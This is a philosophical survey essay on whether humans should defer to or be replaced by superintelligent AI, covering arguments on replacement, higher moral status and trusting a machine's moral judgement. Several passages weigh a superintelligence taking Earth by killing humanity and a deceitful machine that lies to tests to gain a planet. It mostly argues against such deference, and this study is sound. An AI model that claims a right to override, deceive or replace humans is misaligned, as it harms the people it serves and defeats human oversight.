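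The change could also be very slow. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to one after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

Even so, the last generations might lose more than Shiller expects. Many people think raising children is the most important thing they do, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much else in our lives would lose its value if we knew extinction was near. Artificial successors would solve part of this problem. A physicist could hope that they would finish her work, but a cancer researcher might worry that his results would come too late to help humans and would be of no use to successors who can't get cancer.

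None of this gives people a duty to die in the reference case. A couple who choose the healthier of two embryos are not committed to killing a sick child they already have, and Shiller is likewise comparing lives that people might create. An advocate of deference would have to add that death is not too great a sacrifice, although Shiller applies his principle only if people could die out in relative comfort. The advocate would also need to show that people are obliged to make that sacrifice, and that the successors can't wait a century or so for everyone now alive to die naturally. A total utilitarian could defend all of this by citing the enormous loss from delay, but would then not need Shiller's argument. If some people refused, the advocate would still have to explain why the machine may kill them.

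### Three objections and three ways out

Shiller considers the objection that flaws make our lives better because success means more to someone who could have failed. A person who got everything at once might be happy but have a meaningless life. He grants this, but replies that designers could give artificial creatures flaws too, even gambling problems or a tendency to fail in love. He also argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that becoming solvent later will mean more to them.

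Shiller responds to the objection that people could use medicine and genetics to improve themselves instead. He argues that building new lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that artificial intelligence is advancing much faster than our ability to fix human psychology. He also says that even perfected humans would need food and space. After a medical breakthrough, only this claim about resources would still support his reply.

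Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a future that might avoid this cost. It contains no human organisms, but billions of minds running on computers. These minds originally derive from scans of people, and their psychology and virtual bodies are much like ours. Mogensen suggests they might be human in a meaningful sense. If so, humanity could give up farmland without being replaced.

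The remaining objection is that humans, like giant pandas, add to the variety of the world. Shiller replies that designed creatures could vary far more than people, who mostly share the same psychology and goals. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. This is hard to reconcile with his concession that a token number of humans could live on in small communities for that same purpose. The concession is still important, because it means humanity would not go extinct.

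Shiller accepts that sceptics may find his conclusion unacceptable and treat his argument as a reductio, which shows that at least one of its assumptions is false. He suggests three assumptions they might reject. They might deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that anyone could ever know they had. They might claim that humans have a value that nothing else could easily replace, though he thinks it would be ad hoc to say that this value is our naturalness. Or they might claim that we owe future generations very little, which he regards as an extreme view with few adherents.

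### Would replacement benefit anyone?

On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. This view gives no reason to replace humanity, because replacement would make people now alive worse off and leave nobody better off than they would otherwise have been.

Anyone who holds the strict version also has to accept burning the oil, so long as the later inhabitants have lives worth living. Many people therefore prefer a milder view, on which nobody has a duty to have a child, but someone who is going to have one and could just as easily have a happier one should choose the happier one. This explains why burning the oil was wrong, since there would have been future people under either policy. It also supports Shiller, because most people want children, and if an artificial child would have a better life than a human one, the milder view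 seems to imply that they should choose the artificial child. Parents could reply that they want a child of their own, but Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference that the child is silicon.

The strict version doesn't require humanity to continue, either. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who combines a person-affecting view with utilitarianism, sees nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children. For him, what matters is how people die out, and the absence of people afterwards is no loss. Others think that the absence is itself bad, or that it would be an improvement. These three positions lead to different judgements about replacement:

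| What is bad about extinction | Gradual, voluntary replacement by happy, conscious successors | Killing everyone to make room for them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if nobody suffers from it | Terrible |
| Also the loss of what people would have gone on to do or enjoy | Depends on whether the successors make up for the loss | Terrible for those killed, though some would say that the gain outweighs this |
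| Only the suffering and early deaths, since a world without people would be better | Good that humans are gone, but perhaps not that others take their place | Terrible, and most who hold this view forbid it |

*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026) complains that the criteria for treating these three positions as the main ones are unclear. The positions still show how much the argument for replacement depends on what the successors are like. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. But he was a hedonist, so it is hard to see why he would have objected to such a refusal if happier artificial creatures were going to take the children's place.

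Some philosophers wouldn't call replacement by machines human extinction. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define "human" to include any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On this definition, conscious machines could replace all of us and humanity would survive. Two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore take opposite sides on whether machines should replace us.

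The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, would welcome an end to human births but not the creation of billions of new conscious beings. Environmentalists who want humans gone for the sake of other species would have even more reason to oppose Shiller's stronger thesis, since acting on it would eliminate those species too.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. One could use this bias to argue that humans are irreplaceable without finding a quality that artificial creatures would lack. A museum director who cared about a particular painting, and not just about how much beauty the museum contained, would not let a chemist dissolve it to make a slightly better one. Cohen also recognises that people value things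 because of a special relation to them, as a daughter might value her late mother's ring.

The philosopher Johann Frick, whose view Mogensen discusses, holds that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that someone who appreciates this value will care whether humanity continues. That would explain why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want there to be as many humans as possible.

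But if numbers matter so little, Shiller's small communities might satisfy Frick, and artificial creatures could have nearly everything else. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, describes the bias as "non-absolute", so a large enough gain might justify the loss. The bias counts more heavily against the reference case than against Shiller's thesis, because the machine would destroy every existing person as well as the species, while gradual replacement destroys nobody.

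In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can explain many cases like Cohen's without such a bias. They can value historical significance for its own sake, so an old painting may be worth more than a prettier new one. Humanity has a history that no newly built creature could share. But a consequentialist would count that history as one value among others, and enough happiness could still outweigh it.

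Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this kind of protection. Cohen's bias covers only things that are valuable on the whole, which excludes unjust institutions even if they have some good features. Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. We have also driven many other species to extinction, which someone who wants to conserve existing things should find appalling. These wrongs count against the species much more than against a particular child, who committed none of them and whom the machine in the reference case would also kill.

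Conservatism is also hard to combine with a person-affecting view. Many who hold such a view think that adding someone with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Mogensen points out that, on this principle, the added lives can cancel out the value of other good things. Humanity can continue only if new people keep being born, so the value of preserving it may not be enough to make its survival better overall.

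### Successors that might feel nothing

Shiller assumes that artificial creatures could feel, since otherwise they couldn't be happier than we are. He says he can't properly defend this assumption, but he sketches an argument for it. Engineers are already copying the main functions of neurons with increasing success. If neurons control everything we do, then a creature with artificial neurons in the right structure should behave as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think it also had experiences.

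Others are less confident. According to *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, nobody can say definitively whether AI could be conscious, because there is no consensus on the minimum conditions for consciousness. *It probably doesn’t matter whether software can be made sentient* reports that around 40% of philosophers believe future AI systems will be conscious. It also lists a 2024 paper by Shiller among works arguing that consciousness in conventional computer hardware is infeasible or impossible. He could hold that view and still defend replacement, since the successors might run on different hardware.

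An advocate might answer that the gamble is worth taking. Suppose artificial successors had a 40% chance of being conscious, and a conscious one's life would be ten times as good as a human life. The expected value of an artificial life would then be four times that of a human one. But if they replaced all humans and turned out not to be conscious, no people would be left to notice the mistake. Keeping a human population alongside them would guard against that, though it would be somewhat less efficient.

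Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want successors for a different reason. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to save our species. But if Earth were slowly becoming uninhabitable for us, for example because of irreversible climate change, they think people should build humanoid robots to preserve part of that value. An algorithm would select which human traits to pass on, and some robots might learn to imitate particular individuals, as a mother hopes a robot will imitate her dying daughter in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The robots would probably not be conscious as we are, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they could still behave morally and might one day restart life and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

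Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, compares the plan to an insurance policy and worries that it accepts extinction too quickly. The same effort might do more good if it went into preventing extinction, including through AI safety work. Erler concedes that having no plan for the worst case could be irresponsible, but doubts that this one would preserve much. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did, even if we wrote an ambitious novel that no one would ever consciously read. A planet of unconscious robots would have the same defect, so Erler thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

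Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* that they don't want to hasten human extinction, and that people can try to prevent it while also preparing successors. This doesn't fully answer Erler, because the two projects might compete for the same engineers. They largely agree with Erler about consciousness. They hope that the robots would preserve human heritage and create new forms of life that could become conscious, so that "value in the full sense" would return.

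A critic has since associated Vilaça and Lavazza's proposal with "digital eugenics". Vilaça objects that they never advocated extinction or replacing people with superior beings. His reply is fair because the robots in their proposal would take over only if humanity were doomed anyway.

Lavazza and Vilaça briefly consider a superintelligence that takes humanity's place. They suggest that it might be a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it, and they compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel but had both good and bad descendants. Erler thinks such a machine is unlikely to have the qualities they want. In the usual scenarios it feels nothing and pursues a goal its makers specified badly, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Even if the machine turned out to be an admirable heir, that would not excuse the killing, just as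 Cain's good descendants do not excuse Abel's murder.

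## Whether a being can have higher moral status than a human

Suppose a human and a superintelligence are in equally bad pain for an hour, and a doctor has enough medicine for only one of them. If nothing else is at stake, a utilitarian will say that it doesn't matter who gets it. Someone who thinks the superintelligence has a higher moral status will say that the doctor should treat the machine, because its pain matters more. Such a machine would be a super-patient, whereas a super-beneficiary would gain more from the medicine than the human would.

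Having a higher moral status is easy to confuse with having more to lose, because the two often lead to the same choice. If four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard, nearly everyone would sacrifice the dog. The philosopher David DeGrazia points out that a person may lose more by dying than a dog would, so this choice doesn't prove that people have a higher status. To find out whether someone believes in levels of status, we have to ask about cases in which both beings would lose the same amount.

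### Thresholds and degrees

On a threshold view, everyone who has a certain capacity to a sufficient degree has the same moral status. A common choice for this capacity is the ability to respond to reasons, as people do when they return a borrowed car because they promised to. A judge may be much better at this than an average teenager, but both are above the threshold, so they have the same status. On a graded view, status rises with the capacity, so a being with far more of it than humans would have a higher status.

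Kagan's lectures *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2016) set out the best-known graded view. They argue that animals differ from people, and from each other, in how much their lives, pleasures, pains and rights matter. The simplest version of his weighting multiplies the size of a benefit or harm by the status of whoever receives it. Suppose a person has a status of 1 and a dog 0.2. A pain of 10 units then counts as 10 if the person feels it and as 2 if the dog does. Since status depends on psychological capacities that could exceed ours, the scale can extend above humans. If a superintelligence had a status of 5, the same pain would count as 50.

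One of Kagan's arguments against giving people and animals equal moral status appeals to fairness. Many people think we should give priority to whoever is worse off. A mouse's life is short and contains very little compared with a person's, so if mice had the same status as people, they would be among the worst off and we would owe them an enormous amount of help. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan treats the equal-status view as the main rival to his own. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?*, a 2020 review essay, denies that equal status demands too much of us and concludes that status may have no levels.

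If Kagan is right about mice, humans have reason to worry about super-patients. A superintelligence might already have a much better life than any human, which would normally be seen as a reason to give additional resources to humans instead. Kagan's argument suggests that being worse off would strengthen humans' claim much less if they also had a lower status.

A machine's moral status would still have to be extremely high to settle the reference case by itself. If killing eight billion people deprives each of them of forty years of life, the total loss is 320 billion years. A machine that gained a thousand equally good years from Earth would need 320 million times our status for its gain to match that loss. But the formula multiplies status by welfare, so even a small advantage in status would strengthen the claim of a machine that was also a super-beneficiary.

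### Buchanan's ceiling

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that technology could raise a being's moral status to that of a person but probably no higher. A sheep that gained a human's mental powers would become a person. A human who became much better at reasoning would be an enhanced person with the same status as before, just as clever people now count for no more than others. Writers on this subject call a being with higher moral status than a person a "post-person".

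Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there may be more than one threshold. A Spanish school puts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Differences in ability among intermediate students don't change which class they are in, but a student who improves enough moves up. Similarly, all the differences between human minds might fall within one class of moral status, with another class above it. Human equality is therefore compatible with a higher status, though the argument doesn't establish that one exists.

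Buchanan says that nobody has explained what the higher threshold would be like, though he admits that this might only be a failure of imagination. Agar thinks we should expect this failure, because anyone who fully understood how a post-person reasons could reason that way too, and would therefore be a post-person. He argues that higher statuses probably exist, since we already know of three levels, those of rocks, sheep and people, and there is unlimited room for minds better than ours.

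The induction is weak. By similar reasoning, someone who noticed that people gain new legal rights at 16, 18 and 21 might expect to gain more at 90. We can explain why sheep count for more than rocks (they can suffer) and, on Buchanan's view, why people count for more than sheep (they can respond to reasons). Agar can't offer a similar explanation of why some being would count for more than people, and his own theory implies that no human could.

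McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, makes a better attempt to describe the higher threshold. He imagines "supra-persons" whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our present capacities would not be enough for higher status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons emerged as animal minds improved, so further improvement could produce new capacities. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that most people wrongly think they have. They might also be able to experience someone else's thoughts and feelings directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view.

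The second ability would probably make someone a better moral agent, since a supra-person who could feel your pain would know exactly why you wanted it relieved. But it is hard to see why this would make its own pain matter more than yours. McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing, though he finds it "too congenial to be true" that animals fall below the last threshold while everyone else, including us, is above it. His suspicion of any theory with this result is reasonable.

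DeGrazia describes post-persons living in 2145 who speak ten or twelve languages, almost never suffer from weakness of will, and are impartial whenever morality requires it. We would look like haphazard moral agents to them. Buchanan answers that they would be more admirable but would not have a higher status, because we can also give and respond to reasons. DeGrazia thinks this ability comes in degrees. Owners can expect a well-trained dog not to bite their friends, so the dog is slightly accountable. If that doesn't give the dog our status, our own limited accountability may not give us the status of post-persons.

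Buchanan denies that even the cleverest dogs are accountable. His argument seems stronger, because a dog that has learned not to bite can't ask whether the rule is fair. A human could ask a post-person whether its plans for Earth were fair, might object to its answer, and would occasionally be right. Post-persons would reason with us far better than we reason with each other, but we can't reason with dogs at all.

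DeGrazia tentatively prefers to give up levels of status altogether. All beings that can feel would then have the same status, and any differences in how we should treat them would depend on their interests and abilities. The philosopher Thomas Douglas points out that this might not help humans much. A post-person could have more and stronger interests than we have, so others could still owe it more. He also warns that disliking a theory because it would be bad for us is no evidence that it is false.

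### Killing people and sharing with them

People who accept that there could be higher moral statuses disagree about what those statuses would permit. McMahan rejects the idea that people are absolutely inviolable, since most of us would accept killing one innocent person if it were the only way to save a great many others. He supposes for the sake of argument that saving a thousand people from murder would justify killing one. Saving 900 or 950 supra-persons might then justify it too, while it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person.

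These numbers are only illustrations, but they fall far short of what the reference case requires. If killing one human is justified only when it saves 900 supra-persons, and the ratio stays the same for larger numbers, killing eight billion humans would have to save 7.2 trillion. Those supra-persons would also have to be in danger of being killed, whereas the machine in the reference case might only hope to do more good than it does now.

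Agar goes much further. He thinks post-persons could permissibly kill us to produce a great benefit, as researchers kill monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Among persons, killing can be justified only in what he calls "supreme emergencies", where it would prevent a great harm, and not in "supreme opportunities", where it would produce a great benefit. Doctors, for example, may not kill a patient in an experiment, however valuable the results would be. Humans might be ideal experimental subjects for post-persons, because post-persons would be closely related to us. They might also want to use the matter in our brains and bodies for more thinking.

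Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserved, so people could complain only about the decision to create post-persons, not about what post-persons did to them. He concludes that nobody should create them. We have no duty to create such needy beings, and if we don't, their needs will never arise. In the reference case, the superintelligence already exists, so this advice comes too late. If it were a post-person, it would be permitted to take Earth under Agar's argument, which makes that argument one of the most direct for letting higher beings replace us.

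When goods are scarce, Agar expects post-persons to satisfy all their own needs before giving us anything. Similarly, people would object fiercely if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for a Parkinson's drug, even if scientists had developed the drug by experimenting on monkeys. Buchanan would give post-persons no such priority, because he thinks they would have the same moral status as we do. DeGrazia would give them priority only when they had more at stake.

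Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but disputes what Agar infers from how people treat monkeys. People often mistreat animals, but Agar's post-persons never mistreat us, so a fair comparison would be with monkeys in a world where people treated them only as morality allows. If morality required people to compensate monkeys for every harm, the monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without people. This reply might apply to people who live alongside post-persons, but nobody could compensate humans after killing all of them.

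Douglas also argues that the lives of post-persons might be good enough to outweigh the harm to us. He imagines a God-like observer deciding whether to add people to a world full of animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but many of the people would have rich lives, so adding them isn't obviously wrong. Like Shiller's argument, the example is about whom to create, so it doesn't imply that the people may then kill the animals whenever that would make their lives richer.

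### From higher status to permissible sacrifice

McMahan's numbers involve two claims, and someone could accept the first but reject the second. The first is that it takes 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing a supra-person, which would make supra-persons safer than we are but leave us no less safe than before. The second is that 900 supra-persons are enough to justify killing one of us, and only this claim would reduce our protection.

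*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* observes that adults may set up a complicated political system and exclude children from voting in it, and suggests that far more capable beings might have the right to exclude us from theirs. Exclusion would be a serious loss for us. But adults may not kill children for their organs, and a higher being could likewise have a right to run the country without having a right to take our lives.

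Agar recognises two explanations for why a doctor may not kill a patient to benefit other people. The first is that the patient has the capacity for practical reason, which the patient would still have after post-persons arrived. The second is that nobody else involved has a higher moral status, so the patient would lose this protection if post-persons stood to benefit. Agar prefers the second explanation because we already use things of lower status for the sake of those with higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to help people.

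Neither of Agar's examples supports him very well. Carrots have no interests, so feeding them to rabbits wrongs nobody, whatever the rabbits' status. And if we may experiment on monkeys at all, the reason could be something monkeys lack. Before humans evolved, some ape presumably had the highest status on Earth. If Agar is right, that ape was protected from being used for others' benefit until humans evolved, and then lost its protection although nothing about it had changed. More plausibly, the ape's protection always depended on its own traits.

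Nozick raised the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He considered the view that we should apply utilitarianism to animals but never use people merely as means. He then asked whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as we supposedly stand to animals and, if so, whether they could use us for their own purposes. He distinguished three levels of moral status. A being at the top may not be sacrificed for anyone else. A being in the middle may be sacrificed only for beings above it, while a being at the bottom may also be sacrificed for its equals.

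We usually assume that humans have the highest moral status, but we would have exactly the same rights against each other if some beings ranked above us. So we can't learn from our dealings with other humans whether we are at the top or in the middle. We have to ask why people have these rights. If it is because each person has only one life and can decide what to do with it, the reason doesn't depend on rank, and it protects us against a superior being as much as against our neighbours.

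It also matters whether "as we stand to animals" refers to how we treat animals or to how we are morally permitted to treat them. McMahan thinks people kill billions of animals a year for a trivial difference in how much they enjoy their meals. Nozick asks whether the *extra* gain from eating animals rather than something else outweighs the moral harm. Even if people had the status of cows, a superintelligence that applied his test could count only the extra gain from using Earth rather than an uninhabited planet.

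### Intelligence and unconscious minds

The debate about post-persons mostly assumes that higher moral status would come from a better mind, but not every improvement seems relevant to status. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of someone who can run at 100 miles an hour, an ability that is no reason to change their moral status. An advocate of deference has to explain why being extremely good at mathematics is any different. The article also reports J. Gray's argument that radical enhancement could lower someone's status.

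The best explanation is probably that people need some intelligence to understand moral reasons. But Bostrom's paperclip maker might understand them perfectly and not care. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, therefore tie superior status to both advanced moral reasoning and consistently acting on it. They expect some older alien civilisations to have reached this standard, since those that didn't may have destroyed themselves. They want humans to search for these civilisations and learn from them.

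The paperclip maker would fail this test, however clever it was. A machine that passed would take Earth only if doing so were right, so its record of acting rightly can't be what makes taking Earth right. We would still need to know why the machine thought it was right. Its good character would give us a reason to listen to its answer, but we wouldn't owe it our lives, just as students don't owe theirs to a teacher who is morally better than they are.

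A superintelligence might also have no experiences. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) distinguishes what an experience feels like (phenomenal consciousness) from the information processing that goes with it (functional consciousness). The philosopher Ned Block imagined a vast population copying the activity of a brain by radio, with each person playing the part of one neuron. He found it implausible that the arrangement as a whole would feel anything. The people in it would have moral status, but it is hard to see what anyone could owe the arrangement itself.

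If status requires the capacity to feel, nobody would owe an unconscious superintelligence anything for its own sake, though people might have other reasons not to damage it, such as relying on it to run their hospitals. Kagan's formula, which multiplies welfare by status, gives the same result if welfare also requires feeling, because the superintelligence's welfare would be zero.

Some philosophers think agency, the ability to pursue goals, is enough for moral status. Shulman and Bostrom mention Kagan's discussion of unconscious AI systems that might qualify this way, and the 2020 review essay rejects his view that agency is the ultimate basis for counting morally. If he is right, people might wrong an unconscious superintelligence by frustrating its plans, even though it wouldn't mind. On a threshold view, this would make it at most our equal. Its superior agency could make it a super-patient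 only on a graded view. Anyone who holds that view has to accept that the lives of eight billion people who want to go on living might count for less than an unconscious system's plan, even though nobody would be disappointed if the plan failed.

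## Whether better judgement gives a right to be obeyed

A superintelligence might have no more welfare or moral status than a human and still know better than any of us what people ought to do. Bostrom expects it to surpass us at ethics, but only "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Chess is a cognitive pursuit because better thinking produces better moves. Ethics would not be one if moral questions had no correct answers, or if finding them required a capacity for sympathy that a superintelligence could lack.

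### An AI that does whatever is right

Bostrom's 2014 book describes a design proposal called "moral rightness", under which engineers would build an AI to do whatever is objectively right and leave it to find out what that is. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, quotes Bostrom's plan for what the AI should do if there are no suitable moral truths to find. It would either shut itself down or act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were.

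The proposal doesn't guarantee that anyone survives. In Bostrom's own example, the AI turns the universe into hedonium. Haggstrom describes a bleaker possibility, in which the AI discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best achievable total would then be zero, so the AI would exterminate everything that can feel. Many people report being mostly happy, but Haggstrom sees no reason why we couldn't have evolved to be deluded about that.

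Bostrom also considers a weaker goal, under which the AI would choose whichever morally permissible act humanity's extrapolated volition prefers. This could save us if our sacrifice were admirable but optional. It wouldn't help if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, because on that theory only the best available act is permissible.

People who build such an AI do all their deferring in advance, since it will act without asking anyone if it later concludes that humanity should end. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, asks whether we would be willing to let humanity gradually die out, and a society of lizards fill the universe, if that turned out to be right. KatjaGrace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, asked an online reading group whether an objective morality that we didn't care about would be relevant at all. One member replied that moral norms tend to override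 other norms by definition, but that "definitions don't move atoms". Both points seem right. Someone who doesn't care about morality might not do what it requires, but she is still required to do it. To deny that humans owe the sacrifice, she would have to dispute the machine's conclusion.

### Believing a better moral judge

In the reference case, people already believe the machine's report about how much good Earth could support. Suppose the machine also tells them that they ought to let it have the planet. Should they believe this too, because the machine is a better judge than they are?

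The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an expert's belief should sometimes replace your own reasons, rather than join them as one more piece of evidence. Suppose a mycologist can tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones 99% of the time, and you can 70% of the time. If you overrule her whenever you disagree, you will be right only 70% of the time, so you do best by ignoring your hunches. Zagzebski thinks you should defer in this way when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the expert believes than by working it out yourself.

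Jennifer Lackey objects that this leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. If a cult leader's word has replaced his followers' own reasons, they can't hold an outrageous demand against him. Zagzebski's test allows a reply, because followers must keep judging whether he is trustworthy, and an outrageous demand is evidence that he isn't. If a machine told humanity to die, people would therefore have a reason to re-examine its credentials, however good these had looked before.

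Many philosophers think taking someone's word on a moral question differs from taking it on a question about mushrooms. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a reliable friend, who says it is, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. Hills thinks we should aim for understanding, partly because an act has moral worth only when someone does it for the reasons that make it right.

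This is a good reason to ask the machine for an explanation, but a weaker reason to disbelieve it if the explanation never comes. If a trustworthy ethics committee says a procedure would wrong an unconscious patient, a doctor who can't see why should probably still follow its advice, since the patient matters more than the doctor's moral education. An advocate of deference can argue that the enormous good at stake in the reference case likewise matters more than humans' moral education.

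Sarah McGrath raises a problem about identifying moral experts. We can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but we have no independent way to check the moral facts. We can only compare the supposed expert's verdicts with our own, and where they differ, the comparison doesn't show who is wrong. Current tests of AI have a similar limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that these tests focus mainly on whether language models match human judgements. A machine could pass by judging as well as we do, which wouldn't show that it judges better than we do where it disagrees with us.

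A partial answer to McGrath is that the machine would have earned some trust if it had often reached verdicts that surprised us and then given arguments that persuaded us after long reflection. Many people have come to accept moral conclusions they once found absurd. But a superintelligence might also be able to persuade us of things that aren't true, so our later agreement would be weaker evidence that it was right than it seems.

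In his chapter, Conitzer suggests that the arguments might not be available to us at all. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests, and writes short memoirs by the humans. In one, the humans perform only tasks that fit the ants' concepts, so they spear anteaters and build bridges but have no idea what to do when the ants start dying in large numbers. In another, the humans can act as they choose, and they farm anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to accelerate some of them to nearly the speed of light.

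Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be the same sort of creature. This is a problem for Bostrom's idea of asking a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had better minds. It also makes Hills's demand for understanding hard to meet. Humans, unlike ants, can ask for reasons, but we might not be able to understand some of them, and people would then have to decide whether to die for a conclusion they could never understand.

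Delacroix thinks we keep revising our answer to how we should live, and worries that our "moral muscles" would waste away if we made a habit of leaving this work to machines. A population that had delegated its moral questions for generations would struggle to assess a request for its own extinction. She also rejects the idea that ethics has a final answer for a machine to discover. If she is right, extinction would be an especially bad choice, since it would leave no people to revise the answer.

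### How reliable the machine would need to be

Suppose that, before the machine speaks, you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that morality requires humanity's sacrifice. If it does, the machine will always say so. If it doesn't, the machine will still say so 1% of the time, because of a mistake or a lie. The machine now says that morality requires it. The probability that this is true is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

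or about 9%. In 100,000 situations like this, the machine would correctly call for the sacrifice 100 times and wrongly call for it 999 times. Its word has made the claim about ninety times more likely, but the claim is still probably false.

Higher reliability can change the answer, depending on where you start:

| How often the machine makes the claim when it is false | Probability that it is true, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
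|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 9% |

The starting figures are only illustrations. Someone who already thought total utilitarianism was as likely as not to require the sacrifice would be 99% sure after hearing from a machine with a 1% error rate. So a sceptic can't rely on arithmetic alone and has to defend the low starting figure. The best defence is probably that few moral beliefs seem as secure to us as the belief that it would be wrong to kill everyone. One difficulty, raised by a member of KatjaGrace's reading group, is that our gut feelings about ethics come from our evolutionary history. A superintelligence without that history might dismiss them as arbitrary. But the same member pointed out that philosophers test moral theories against such feelings, and that an AI without them might have no way to begin.

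Showing that a machine is reliable enough would be difficult. To be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one false claim in 10,000, you would need to test it on about 30,000 independent cases with known answers and find no errors. A deceitful machine could also answer every test honestly and lie only when lying could gain it a planet.

For the same reason, greater intelligence would not necessarily help. If there is a 1% chance that the machine would lie to get Earth, the rate of false claims can't fall much below 1%, however wise the machine is. A second machine would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two machines with 1% error rates would then both be wrong only 0.01% of the time, which would raise the 9% to 91%. But two copies of the same system would tend to make the same mistakes and might share an interest in the outcome.

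### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

If great intelligence brings moral goodness with it, there may be a reason to trust a superintelligence that doesn't depend on its track record. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) sets out the initial case for this. Smarter people tend to be better at reasoning and learning, which should include reasoning and learning about morality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence about machines. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis, and the scientists who opposed Hitler shared human emotions that an AI might not have.

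According to the orthogonality thesis, great intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom (2012) gives the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. That skill is equally useful for curing malaria and for counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

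The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a machine could know that killing people is wrong and not care. But Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a superintelligence might lack some faculty that full understanding requires and still be superb at planning. This qualifies his earlier claim about moral thinking, since a machine might plan better than any human but be a worse judge of right and wrong.

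Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is more hopeful. He starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether paperclips count if they are only 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left with any paper to clip. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its final goal is. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for the most coherent fit among its beliefs and possible goals.

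Coherence also has to extend over time. Petersen uses Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified when the day arrives, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Hortense seems more like two agents with conflicting aims than one agent with an odd preference.

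A coherent machine would therefore cooperate with its future selves. Petersen argues that because software can copy and split itself, it would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between its own goals and its designers' goals. The designers' goals also blend into other people's. The machine would end up looking for a coherent combination of everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this search is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

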